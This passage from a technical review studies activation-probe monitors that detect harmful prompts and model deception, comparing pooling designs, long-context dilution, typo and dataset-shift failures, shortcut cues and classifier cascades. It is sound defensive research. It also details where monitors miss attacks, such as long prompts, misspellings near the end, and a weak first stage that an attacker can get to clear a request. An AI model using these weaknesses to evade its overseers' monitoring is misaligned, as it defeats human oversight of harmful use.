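| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.1 | 9.5 | 38.14 |
| Rolling-window attention | 3.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 2.64 |
| Trained with rolling windows, used with MultiMax | 1.7 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 2.50 |

In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the attention probe missed most of the long attacks and flagged none of the 812 ordinary long prompts. The percentages they report fit 203 misses out of 231 attacks. Dilution would produce this pattern. They write that the probe "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", but that would mean too many false alarms, which is the opposite of what their results show.

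The MultiMax probes had the opposite problem. The 20-head version caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of ordinary long prompts, so a flag was almost no evidence that a long prompt was harmful. The 10-head version flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts. A larger sum of maxima would explain the difference, although the two probes may also have learned different value vectors.

A probe trained with attention and then switched to a maximum gave false alarms on 44.0% of ordinary long prompts. A token with almost no attention weight has almost no effect on the training loss, so training does little to correct its value if it is high. The maximum does not use the attention weights, so it picks up these high values. When the maximum was used in training too, the probe learned to keep them low, at least in short texts.

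Training with rolling windows had a similar benefit. A harmless text adds to the loss if any of its windows scores high, so training lowers stray high values throughout the text. After this training, taking the highest single value raised the false positive rate only from 1.2% to 1.9%.

The rolling-window probe missed seven of the 231 long attacks and flagged ten of the 812 ordinary long prompts. It also missed slightly fewer short attacks than the attention probe. The results on long prompts show that the language model's activations still hold evidence of an attack at this length. If the model's own attention layers had lost that evidence, no pooling rule could have separated long attacks from ordinary long prompts this well.

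A lower threshold for long prompts might have recovered some of the attacks that the attention probe missed. The probe raised no false alarms on long prompts, so lowering the threshold would not necessarily have flagged many harmless ones. Whether this would work depends on how much the scores of harmless long prompts vary. In the earlier example, the token raises the output by 0.03 in a text of 1,000 tokens but by only 0.00003 in a text of a million, and ordinary differences between code files could easily hide the smaller increase. Kramár and colleagues report errors at only one threshold and give no AUROC for long prompts.

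Rolling windows helped much less with the other unfamiliar attacks. In one set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a story, and a language model checked that the resulting answer was still harmful. The rolling-window probe missed 42.5% of these and the attention probe missed 43.4%. Both probes missed 2.4% of attacks combined with known jailbreaks. On attacks that developed over several turns, the rolling-window probe missed 26.3% and the attention probe missed 35.9%, but the rolling-window probe flagged 11.5% of harmless security conversations, compared with 3.3% for the attention probe.

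### Length effects in shorter texts

Pooling rules can also perform differently on texts of a few hundred tokens. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested probes that detect hallucinations (false statements by a language model) in long factual answers. Max pooling had the highest average AUROC in all six combinations of model and length limit. On Mistral-Nemo, its lead over mean pooling grew from 0.081 with a limit of 256 tokens to 0.121 with a limit of 1,024.

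This fits the dilution argument, but the paper warns against attributing the change to length alone, because the prompts and the share of false answers also changed. For the largest model at 1,024 tokens, two other methods came within 0.005 of max pooling.

Dilution doesn't explain every failure on longer texts. Bakker and Louizos's attention probes did worse on long answers than mean-pooled probes, which also dilute single tokens.

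### Training on long texts instead

An attention probe can learn a larger lead in attention scores if its training data includes long texts. Kramár and colleagues trained one this way, and its weighted error was 2.38%, lower than that of any other probe they tested. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. (These two rates don't correspond to whole numbers of the 231 attacks and 812 ordinary prompts, so the test set for this probe may have been slightly different.)

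The ordinary architecture can therefore handle prompts of this length. The probe failed because it had been trained on short texts and was then applied to much longer ones.

But training on long texts cost 22 times as much. If Gemini's activations had 8,192 entries per token, like those of Llama-3.3-70B, the activations for a single prompt of 900,000 tokens would take up about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. That is more than half the space needed for 3,175 texts of 500 tokens each. The researchers could no longer fit all the activations in the accelerators' memory at once, so they had to move data in and out during training, use smaller batches and mix short and long texts in each pass. They also built custom data-loading software, which made the accelerators about five times as productive.

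The rolling-window probe came close to that result using only short training texts. Its weighted error was 0.26 points higher, a small difference compared with the variation between seeds. For this shift in length, changing the architecture could therefore largely replace changing the training data. Training on long texts takes more resources, which may be acceptable for one final probe but would add up quickly for a developer trying many designs.

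### A search over 2,500 designs

Kramár and colleagues also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes variations on a program, tests them and builds on the ones that score well. It started from an ordinary attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs.

The search scored each design by its worst weighted error. The weights for false alarms were 200 on ordinary short requests, 40 on ordinary long prompts, and 6.7 on harmless security texts. The weight for missed attacks, short or long, was 4. Flagging 1% of ordinary short requests was as bad as missing half of the attacks.

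Early in the search, AlphaEvolve arrived at the MultiMax idea on its own, with learned weights for adding up the heads. The final design is more complicated. It passes each activation through an MLP to get $y_t$, then computes several features per token and multiplies each by a learned gate:

$$V_t = (W_p\, y_t) \odot \mathrm{softplus}(W_g\, y_t)$$

$W_p$ and $W_g$ are learned matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$, is always positive, so a gate can strengthen or weaken a feature but not reverse its sign. For each feature, the probe keeps the maximum over all tokens and the negative of the minimum. For a feature with values −1, 3 and −1, these are 3 and 1. A final linear layer computes a weighted sum of these values across all features.

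The minimum lets the probe use a single token as strong evidence that a text is harmless, which MultiMax can't do as directly. Two penalties in training keep the weights small and encourage the features to differ from each other.

Retrained on the final training data, this design had a weighted error of 2.53%. It missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of ordinary long prompts. It had the lowest false positive rate on ordinary short requests, at 0.1%.

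Kramár and colleagues say this design handles long prompts after training only on short texts. Its weights were trained only on short texts, but the search that chose the design tested candidates on long texts and kept the ones that did well. Both the paper's main text and its appendix count missed attacks in long prompts as part of this feedback, but the main text leaves out false alarms on long prompts, while the appendix includes them. The rolling-window probe is clearer evidence that a design can work without long texts in training, although its inventors also knew that long prompts were the problem to solve.

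The search also improved the probe less than its own scores indicated. By those scores, it closed about half of the gap between the original attention probe and a perfect one, but on the final test the error fell by 28%, from 3.53% to 2.53%. With thousands of candidates and noisy scores, some designs look good because of a lucky seed, and the researchers suspect this caused an early jump in the results. They reduced the problem by training each design with several seeds.

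This kind of search can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve jailbreaks, the scoring counted a missing response as a success, so early runs produced very long prompts that crashed the server.

### How much of the gain comes from architecture

Kramár and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into finding a good architecture than into trying many seeds. They trained each design with 100 random seeds. With the median seed, the weighted error was 6.4% for the mean-pooled linear probe and 2.5% for the best design. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation error instead of the median seed reduced this error by 0.8 percentage points on average, and by only 0.3 points for a typical design.

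This comparison overstates the advantage of architecture over seed choice. The paper's table of seed results gives the lowest median as 2.7%, not 2.5%, and the linear probe was probably undertrained, as it was on public datasets. With the attention probe as the baseline, the gain from architecture is 1.1 points, from 3.8% to 2.7%. That is still larger than the average gain from choosing a seed, but not many times larger.

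Attention probes trained with different seeds differed by more than that. The one with the lowest test error reached 1.8%, better than any probe the researchers selected by validation. Missing 88% of long attacks would alone have added 1.5 points to its error, leaving only 0.3 points for all other mistakes, compared with about 2 points for the selected attention probe. So this probe almost certainly caught many of the long attacks, even though it was trained only on short texts.

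The researchers could not have found that seed with their validation set, which contained only short texts. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the selected seed closer to the best one. A few dozen long prompts might be enough, and using them would take far less compute than training on long texts, because each finished probe scores them only once. The 1.8% is an optimistic target, though, since it comes from picking the best of 100 seeds on the test set itself.

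Rolling windows made good results much more reliable. The median seed had an error of 2.7% and the best had 2.2%, so almost any seed would have given a developer a decent probe. A new architecture can also increase error. The 10-head MultiMax probe had a median error of 7.6%, which was higher than the linear probe's.

The best designs are too close to rank. Kramár and colleagues used resampling to estimate how often one design would beat another if they trained 100 new seeds of each and picked the best of each on validation data. The rolling-window probe beat the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time and the version that switches to MultiMax 48% of the time. These figures account for random variation between seeds but not for the choice of test texts, so we can be confident of even the rolling-window probe's lead over the attention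 probe only on these test texts.

The rolling-window probe's lead depends on long attacks. If the attention probe had missed only 3.0% of them, as the rolling-window probe did, and its other errors had stayed the same, its weighted error would have been about 2.0%, lower than the rolling-window probe's 2.64%. On this evidence, an operator who never receives long prompts would have little reason to prefer rolling windows. On public datasets without a shift in length, the ordinary attention probe did slightly better.

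The ranking also depends on how errors are weighted. The earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, so missing every long attack added less than 0.4 percentage points to the weighted error. The ordinary attention probe missed 92.2% of long attacks and the best rolling-window probe missed 14.7%, but their weighted errors were close, at 0.94% and 0.87%. The attention probe even ranked ahead of the AlphaEvolve design, which missed 30.3% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight because the old one had led to very high miss rates.

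## How misspellings, new subjects and misleading cues affect detection

Real inputs differ from a probe's training texts in length, and they also contain typing errors, subjects that the training data doesn't cover, and harmless questions asked in alarming words. Reading more tokens makes a probe much less sensitive to typing errors, but it helps far less when the probe has learned the wrong distinction from its training data.

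### Typing errors near the end of a message

Language models usually handle typing errors well. When David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of "Crance", the model treated this as a misspelling of France and answered Paris. But the activation at the end of the question pointed 44.2° away from the one for the correctly spelled question.

To see how far such an effect spreads, the researchers mistyped single letters in longer prompts and compared the activations token by token. At the mistyped word, the activation turned by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer, while its length barely changed. For comparison, the final activations of two different prompts are 34.6° apart on average in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Ten tokens later, the effect of the typo had shrunk to less than 15% of its original size, probably because later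 activations also draw on many correctly spelled tokens.

The angle limits how much a linear probe's score can change. If an activation $h$ turns by an angle $\theta$ into $h'$ and keeps its length, then

$$|w^\top h' - w^\top h| \le \|w\|\,\|h'-h\| = 2\,\|w\|\,\|h\|\,\sin(\theta/2)$$

A 50° turn moves the activation by about 85% of its length. A typo ten tokens before the end turns the final activation by only 4.7°, which moves it by 8%. A probe that reads only the final token should therefore be sensitive to errors right next to that token and fairly robust to earlier ones.

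David and colleagues tested how typing errors affect five probes for malicious prompts, which they trained on 168,440 texts from 29 public datasets. They first added about three small errors to each test message, mostly near the end. For example, they mistyped the last word and replaced a final question mark with a full stop. In a second test, they mistyped every other word. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's detection rate fell at a 1% false positive rate.

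| Probe | Tokens it reads | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token of the message | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, mean | Last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| MLP, mean | All | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention with MLP | All | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax with MLP | All | 0.5 | 3.9 |

With misspellings near the end of a message, the single-token probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, although its AUROC fell only from 0.9980 to 0.9925. The researchers measured this drop after resetting the threshold to flag 1% of the misspelled harmless messages, so resetting the threshold doesn't prevent it.

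An MLP reading the same single token lost 12.5 points, so a more flexible classifier doesn't help either. This also rules out the training procedure as the main explanation, because the researchers trained the MLP much like the full-sequence probes. Those probes lose less because they read more tokens. A plain average over 16 tokens removed almost all of the loss, so learned attention isn't necessary here.

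### Errors throughout a message

The pooling rule mattered much more when the text was misspelled throughout. The three full-sequence probes use the same kind of MLP and the same training settings, so the differences between their results come mostly from the pooling rule. The mean-pooling probe lost 16.8 points, while the attention and MultiMax probes lost fewer than four.

David and colleagues attribute the difference to how each rule treats damaged tokens. For example, if a harmful message has five intact tokens with a value of 3 and five damaged ones with a value of −1, the mean is 1. If the intact tokens have attention scores 2 higher than the damaged ones, they get 88% of the weight and an attention head returns 2.52. A MultiMax head returns 3. The explanation is plausible, but they support it only with detection rates and don't report whether damaged tokens get less attention weight.

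Equal weighting can't be the only problem, though, because the linear probe also weights its 16 tokens equally and lost only 4.5 points. Perhaps the MLP gives erratic outputs for activations unlike any in its training data, and the mean includes all of those outputs. Testing a mean-pooled linear probe on the whole message would help to settle this. The attention probe's lead over the 16-token average is also smaller than the variation between its training runs.

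Mistyping every second word is a stress test, since people normally make far fewer errors. With this many errors, Llama-3.1-8B gave an equivalent response to only half of the harmless prompts and 63% of the malicious ones. Some of the change in the activations therefore reflects a change in how the model handled the requests.

A developer can also make a single-token probe more robust to typing errors without changing how it pools. Training on messages with random typing errors reduced the loss caused by errors near the end of the message from 12.0 to 3.7 points. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, and reading the activation at the end of that text, reduced it to 0.6 points. This works like the suffix probe of Cunningham and colleagues and moves the reading point away from the errors. The system discards the added text before the model writes its answer.

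### Unfamiliar datasets

A new dataset usually brings new subjects, formats and writing styles all at once, whereas typing errors leave the subject of a message unchanged. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect of new datasets by training probes on all but one of a collection of malicious and harmless datasets and testing them on the one left out. With Llama-3.1-8B, a last-token logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when its training and test texts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Across four language models, AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

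Six of the 17 datasets contained only malicious texts and five only harmless ones. A probe could label texts from these 11 datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. A classifier identified the source dataset correctly 89% of the time from raw activations and 96.6% of the time from sparse autoencoder features.

To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset in turn and calculated

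$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ after training on all the datasets and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its coefficient without dataset $i$. If a coefficient of 0.8 drops to 0.1 when a collection of emails is left out, $r_j$ is at most 0.125, and the feature may detect email formatting rather than attacks. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features depended on particular datasets.

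Fomin tried several standard remedies, including class balancing, reweighting the training texts and projecting out part of the activation space. None closed the gap. The directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that indicate an attack, so removing the dataset directions also removes some information about attacks.

These probes read only one token, but David and colleagues repeated the test with all five of their designs. Seven of their 29 datasets contain both malicious and harmless texts, so they could calculate AUROC and a detection rate for each of those seven. The table gives the averages for correctly spelled texts.

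| Probe | AUROC on new datasets | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 38.9% |
| Linear, mean of last 16 | 0.863 | 44.3% |
| MLP, mean | 0.844 | 40.6% |
| Attention with MLP | 0.918 | 46.3% |
| MultiMax with MLP | 0.879 | 44.3% |

The single-token probe detected 97.4% on familiar datasets and 58.5 points less on new ones. The attention probe did best on the new datasets, but its 7.4-point lead over the single-token probe is small compared with that drop. The lead is also uncertain, because results varied widely among the seven datasets.

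No design is reliably better across the individual datasets. The next table gives the share of texts in each dataset that each of three probes classified correctly, at a threshold of 0.5, after training without that dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Linear, last token | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Attacks planted in tool results | 100.0% | 56.1% | 6.6% |
| LLMail | Attacks in emails | 79.0% | 22.7% | 22.4% |
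| AgentDojo | Attacks on AI agents (99% malicious) | 21.7% | 77.5% | 28.4% |
| xLAM | Harmless tool use | 7.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| APIGen-MT | Harmless tool use over several turns | 0.4% | 2.8% | 2.9% |

The linear probe scored perfectly on InjecAgent but also flagged 92.7% of the harmless tool use in xLAM. MultiMax flagged almost none of xLAM but missed most of the attacks in InjecAgent. Neither probe seems to have learned to tell an attack from ordinary tool use. On APIGen-MT, every design flagged more than 97% of the harmless conversations, so choosing a different pooling rule would not have helped.

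### Learning the wrong cue

A probe that relies on the format of a dataset is an example of shortcut learning. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) uses this term for models that rely on superficial but predictive patterns instead of the intended signals. Testing the probe on new texts with the same pattern doesn't reveal the shortcut, because it still works on them.

Probes that classify whole texts are especially prone to relying on misleading cues. Suppose that most harmful conversations in a training set mention a pathogen and few harmless ones do. The label applies to the whole conversation, so it doesn't indicate that the harm lies in the request rather than the pathogen's name. An attention probe can reduce its training loss by giving the name a high attention score and a high value. Learned attention weights therefore don't prevent the probe from relying on a misleading cue, and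 they can let a single word determine its score.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes of harmfulness depend on such patterns in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each last-token classifier on one dataset of malicious prompts and one of harmless prompts. The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were usually more than 95% accurate too, so telling the malicious and harmless prompts in these datasets apart hardly requires an understanding of harm.

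The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts but keep their sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B trained on AdvBench, a dataset of malicious prompts, classified only 20.6% of these harmless prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased them so that they no longer resembled the original requests, the probe classified 96.0% as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probe had learned the phrasing of malicious requests rather than their meaning.

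The experiment may overstate the role of phrasing. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A language model that can understand the misspelling "Crance" may also recognise the original request in some of these versions. Rephrasing would remove both the garbled wording and the sentence structure, so the removal of either could explain the recovery to 96.0%.

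There is better evidence that the probes depend on single words. On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time. The attention probe for high-stakes conversations had a similar weakness. In the experiment with replaced words, logistic regression and an MLP failed almost as badly as the main classifier, so more flexible classifiers did not solve the problem.

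More varied training data seems to help with some of these failures. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, using one small dataset. It detected only 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench. David and colleagues trained a linear probe on the same model's last layer, using 28 datasets and also excluding the test dataset. It detected 96.0% of AdvBench and 43.0% of HarmBench. The two studies also differ in the number of training texts and the type of classifier, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

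Pooling also helped on HarmBench, where David and colleagues' attention probe detected 64.2% and the 16-token average detected 65.5%. The main gain again came from using more than one token rather than from learned weights.

Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether the prompts were harmful, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. They take this as evidence that the models understand harmfulness but the probes don't use that understanding. However, they report this test only for the original prompts, not for those with replaced words. Word counts can also separate the original prompts.

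### Alarming words in harmless conversations

A probe for biological or chemical weapons has to distinguish dangerous requests from legitimate questions that use the same terms. The training data already included many harmless scientific conversations, but false alarms persisted. He and colleagues therefore changed the pooling rule so that no single high-scoring window of tokens could decide the result.

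Their penalty on uneven scores, which applies only to harmless texts, works as follows. Each window with score $\bar{z}_t$ gets a weight $p_t = \sigma(\bar{z}_t/2)$, so suspicious windows count more. With $\mu$ as the weighted average score, the penalty is the weighted variance:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar{z}_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}$$

Ten windows with equal scores give a penalty of zero, but nine windows at −3 and one at 3 give a penalty of about 8. Training multiplies the penalty by 0.01 and adds it to the ordinary loss.

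The researchers tested the pooling rule and the penalty separately. The table shows the log-space AUROC on the biological test sets, where guessing would give about 2%. The baseline, from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gives the highest-scoring windows the most weight in training.

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.4% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| Average of the top eight windows | 78.8% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
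| The same, with the penalty | 82.2% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from the pooling rule. On the chemical test sets, the rule added only about one to two points, and on Llama-3.1-8B this gain was smaller than the variation between training runs.

Detection depended strongly on which harmless texts were in the test. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rolling-window attention probe had a log-space AUROC of 93.4% when the harmless texts were ordinary chats. It scored only 19.6% when the harmful and harmless conversations were both about biology, while the new probe scored 68.3%. The ordinary chats contain few biological terms, so a probe can avoid false alarms on them by reacting to vocabulary.

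On Gemma-2-9B, a softmax probe, which uses a simpler rule, nearly matched the new probe on the same biology conversations (73.1% compared with 74.0%). An attention probe reached only 32.1%, but He and colleagues used one learning rate for all the designs, and it may not have suited the attention probe.

They also wrote 448 clearly harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and translations, that contain terms associated with biological weapons. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these than on the main biological tests. The new probe's AUROC was 1.5 to 2.7 points above the baseline, but it was not the best on either model. It also raised false alarms about strategy for *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease.

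Pooling over several windows thus reduces false alarms from isolated words, but it can't help when a long harmless conversation produces high scores throughout. The training data then has to include more such conversations, or the probe needs better features. (None of these tests covers a determined adversary, and inputs that someone has optimised against a probe can defeat it.)

### Replies the monitored model did not write

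Real examples of a model misbehaving are rare, so developers often train probes on replies from another model or on replies the monitored model wrote when told to misbehave. This can work well for openly harmful content, as it did for the unsafe-reply probes in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, which were trained on a public dataset.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), probes detected deception much better when the model was instructed to deceive than when it deceived spontaneously. The paper compares probes trained on the monitored model's own replies with probes trained on a fixed dataset. On instructed deception, both kinds had AUROCs from 0.90 to 1.00. On spontaneous deception, the probes trained on the fixed dataset were close to guessing, with AUROCs of 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.53 for Llama-3.3-70B. Training on the model's own replies raised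 these figures only to 0.61 and 0.72.

The type of deception therefore mattered more than who wrote the training replies. Even the models' own replies contained few spontaneous lies, which made up 9% of the deceptive test replies for the smaller model and 4% for the larger one. If the training data had a similar mix, the probes learned mainly from instructed lies.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly. Probes trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous cases, and no better than chance when they also had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. One possible reason is that an instruction to lie leaves traces in the activations of the reply, and a probe can learn to detect those traces, which spontaneous lies don't have.

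But probes trained on artificial examples can still work in more realistic settings. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in such settings. The team's forum post, *detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, describes two training sets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with replies to simple role-playing scenarios. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. Those chats had nothing to do with deception, so the 1% doesn't show how often the probe would flag an honest reply from a model under pressure to lie.

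### Telling a pooling problem from a data problem

A developer whose probe fails on new texts can label some of them, retrain the same design on part of this sample and test it on the rest. If the retrained probe does well, the activations and pooling rule were adequate and the original training data was the problem. The linear deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues passed this test on nine of ten datasets. If the retrained probe still fails but another pooling rule succeeds on the same texts, the problem is pooling. The results on typing errors show that both problems can occur together, since new data and more tokens both helped.

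When labels from the new setting are scarce, restricting what the probe can learn may help. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reduces each activation to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. With the right components, linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B did nearly as well on three new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. Choosing the components is the difficult part, and the study does it partly by having a language model judge what each one represents.

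In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) found a similar benefit from simpler directions. They compared probes that use the difference between class averages with probes that use optimised linear boundaries, combining scores from every layer in both cases. On familiar benchmarks, the optimised boundaries did better, with an average AUROC of 0.954 compared with 0.911. On the hardest benchmarks outside the training data, the class averages separated safe from unsafe prompts more reliably. Unlike a class average, an optimised boundary can use any detail that separates the training classes, including details specific to one benchmark.

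## What probes cost and how they are combined with larger classifiers

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe for high-stakes conversations missed more than half of them. Such a probe can still be useful if it only selects which texts to send to a larger, slower classifier. The benefit depends on how much computation the probe saves and whether it selects the right texts.

### What the cost ratios count

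McKenzie and colleagues describe their probe as about a million times more efficient than comparable language model classifiers, measured in arithmetic operations per token. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter, while the attention probe multiplies each activation by two vectors of 8,192 entries.

| Classifier | Operations per token | Multiple of the attention probe |
|---|---|---|
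| Attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 16,384 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 billion | 122,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 billion | 980,000 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24 billion | 1.5 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 140 billion | 8.5 million |

The factor of a million therefore applies to the comparison with classifiers of 8 to 12 billion parameters, which were about as accurate as the probe. The operation count slightly favours the probe, because it treats a multiplication and the addition that follows as two operations for language models but one for the probe. Using the same counting method for both would halve the ratios.

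Kramár and colleagues report a saving of more than 10,000 times. Their probe has an MLP before its heads, which would take about 1.7 million operations per token if Gemini's activations had 8,192 entries. A classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 10,000 times as many, so the two claims are compatible even though they differ by a factor of 100. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a linear probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the monitored model, a saving of only 1,000 times. They call this figure illustrative because the true figure depends on confidential details of Anthropic's models.

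The difference between these ratios hardly matters to an operator. Even a linear probe that reads every layer, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, would need only about 1.3 million operations per token on a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B, or 0.001% of what the model needs. When a probe uses this little compute, the total compute for monitoring depends almost entirely on how often a larger classifier has to run.

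### What the ratios leave out

All these figures apply only if the monitored model has already processed the text. If it hasn't, scoring the text with a probe on Llama-3.3-70B takes 140 billion operations per token, nearly nine times as many as an 8-billion-parameter classifier takes. The operator also needs access to the activations, which a company using another developer's model through an ordinary text interface doesn't have.

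Storage matters mainly during development, since a probe in use can update its score token by token and discard each activation. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month. They spent about $7,000 on computing for the whole project, including failed experiments. Storage grows with the number of layers. The 3,175 texts of 500 tokens that take up 26 gigabytes for one layer would need about 2.1 terabytes for 80.

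Updating the monitored model also creates work, because it changes the activations. Shire and Kim found that an update could raise a fixed probe's false positive rate from 1% to 15%. Computing new activations takes little compute when the training texts are short. The 8,000 synthetic high-stakes texts contain about 800,000 tokens in total, fewer than one of the longest prompts in Google's tests. Training a probe on stored activations took McKenzie and colleagues at most two hours on one graphics processor. But the developer also has to choose a new threshold and repeat the tests for false alarms and attacks. A separate text classifier doesn't read the monitored model's activations, so an update doesn't change its score for a given text.

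### How large a classifier a probe can replace

Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with classifiers of different sizes. The classifiers were smaller models from the same family as the monitored model, and took about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run. They trained the probes and classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 generated ones and 2,500 that people had written to attack earlier classifiers.

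The probe with an exponential moving average (EMA) and the suffix probe performed better than the 2% classifier and worse than the 9% one. The mean-pooled probe did worse than even the smallest classifier, so Anthropic's headline result, that linear probes match a classifier 2% of the model's size, holds only with a suitable pooling rule. The suffix probe also processes extra tokens, which raises its estimated compute to 3%, more than the 2% classifier it outperforms.

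Retraining the model's final layer as a classifier worked better than any probe. The classifier reuses the computation of the earlier layers, so it adds only about 4% to the compute, yet it performed about as well as the 25% classifier. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve performance further.

Two features of the experiment make these comparisons less certain. The smaller models were trained on less data than a developer would use to optimise them for efficient classification, so a better-trained small model might outperform the probes. The people who wrote the attacks also had no access to the probes, and an attacker who can test prompts against a probe might find its weaknesses more easily than those of a separate classifier.

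### A cascade on 1,000 requests

A cascade runs the probe on every request and the larger classifier on only some of them. With two thresholds, the probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper threshold. The larger classifier classifies those in between.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9. The numbers in this example are invented.

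| Probe score | Requests | Harmful requests | Decision | Harmful requests caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 900 | 1 | Probe clears all | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 90 | 10 | Larger classifier decides | 9 | 2 |
| Above 0.9 | 10 | 9 | Probe flags all | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | | 18 | 3 |

If a fraction $f$ of the requests reaches the larger classifier, and the requests are equally long, the cost is

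$$C = C_{\text{probe}} + f\, C_{\text{large}}$$

Here $f$ is 9%. With a probe that costs 0.1% as much as the larger classifier, the cascade costs 9.1% as much as running the larger classifier on everything.

The cascade can also make fewer mistakes than the larger classifier alone. Suppose the larger classifier, run on all 1,000 requests, would also catch 18 of the harmful ones but raise ten false alarms, eight of them on requests the probe clears. The cascade avoids those eight but raises one that the larger classifier would not. It can reduce mistakes in this way only if the probe and the larger classifier make different ones.

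The one harmful request that scored below 0.1 never reaches the larger classifier, however obvious the harm. This is the main weakness of the design. The attention probe that missed 88% of attacks in long prompts would be a poor first stage for the same reason, if it gave those attacks very low scores. A first stage especially needs to avoid giving harmful requests very low scores, and AUROC doesn't measure these errors separately.

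Cunningham and colleagues also tested a version with one threshold, in which the probe can clear requests but can't flag them. In the example, this would send 100 requests to the larger classifier instead of 90. Their EMA probe and their retrained final layer were the best first stages. Each cut computation by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance. The EMA probe was better for budgets below 5% of the largest model's computation because it uses so little itself. At some settings the cascade slightly outperformed the largest classifier alone, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors. They warn that this advantage may disappear under attack, since an attacker only has to make the weaker first stage clear a harmful request.

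### Sending the middle scores to a larger model

McKenzie and colleagues choose which texts to send to a larger model by rank instead of by fixed thresholds. They score a whole pool of texts with the probe, send the $k$% closest to the median score to the larger model, and average the two scores for each of those texts. For $k = 10$ and 1,000 texts, the larger model reads those ranked from about 451st to 550th. They used the median instead of a score of 0.5 because the probe's scores were poorly calibrated.

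For every larger classifier except prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the combination did better than either part alone. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B performed as well when it read only the 40% of texts nearest the median as it did alone on all of them. The combination generally matched a stronger classifier with a third to a half of the computation. With prompted Llama-3.3-70B, it came close to the best result with much less computation but didn't improve on it.

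Adding a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B to the probe improved the result, even though the model was less accurate than the probe. This gain probably comes from averaging two imperfect scores, and would not require a cascade if compute were no concern.

The median rule suits the test sets, where half of the texts are high-stakes and the median therefore falls near the boundary. It would fail on traffic in which harmful requests are rare. If 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the probe ranks all of them in the top 100, the larger model would receive the requests ranked 451st to 550th, which are all harmless, and none of the doubtful ones. An operator would have to centre the band on the decision threshold instead, which is the simpler of two methods that Kramár and colleagues describe. The median rule also needs a pool of requests to rank, so an operator can't apply it to each request as it arrives.

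### Google's probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash

Kramár and colleagues let the two thresholds vary independently. To find good pairs, they start by sending every request to the larger model. They then reassign requests to the probe from both ends of the score range, beginning with those that add the least error per call to the larger model avoided. Reassigning requests can even reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the larger model is wrong.

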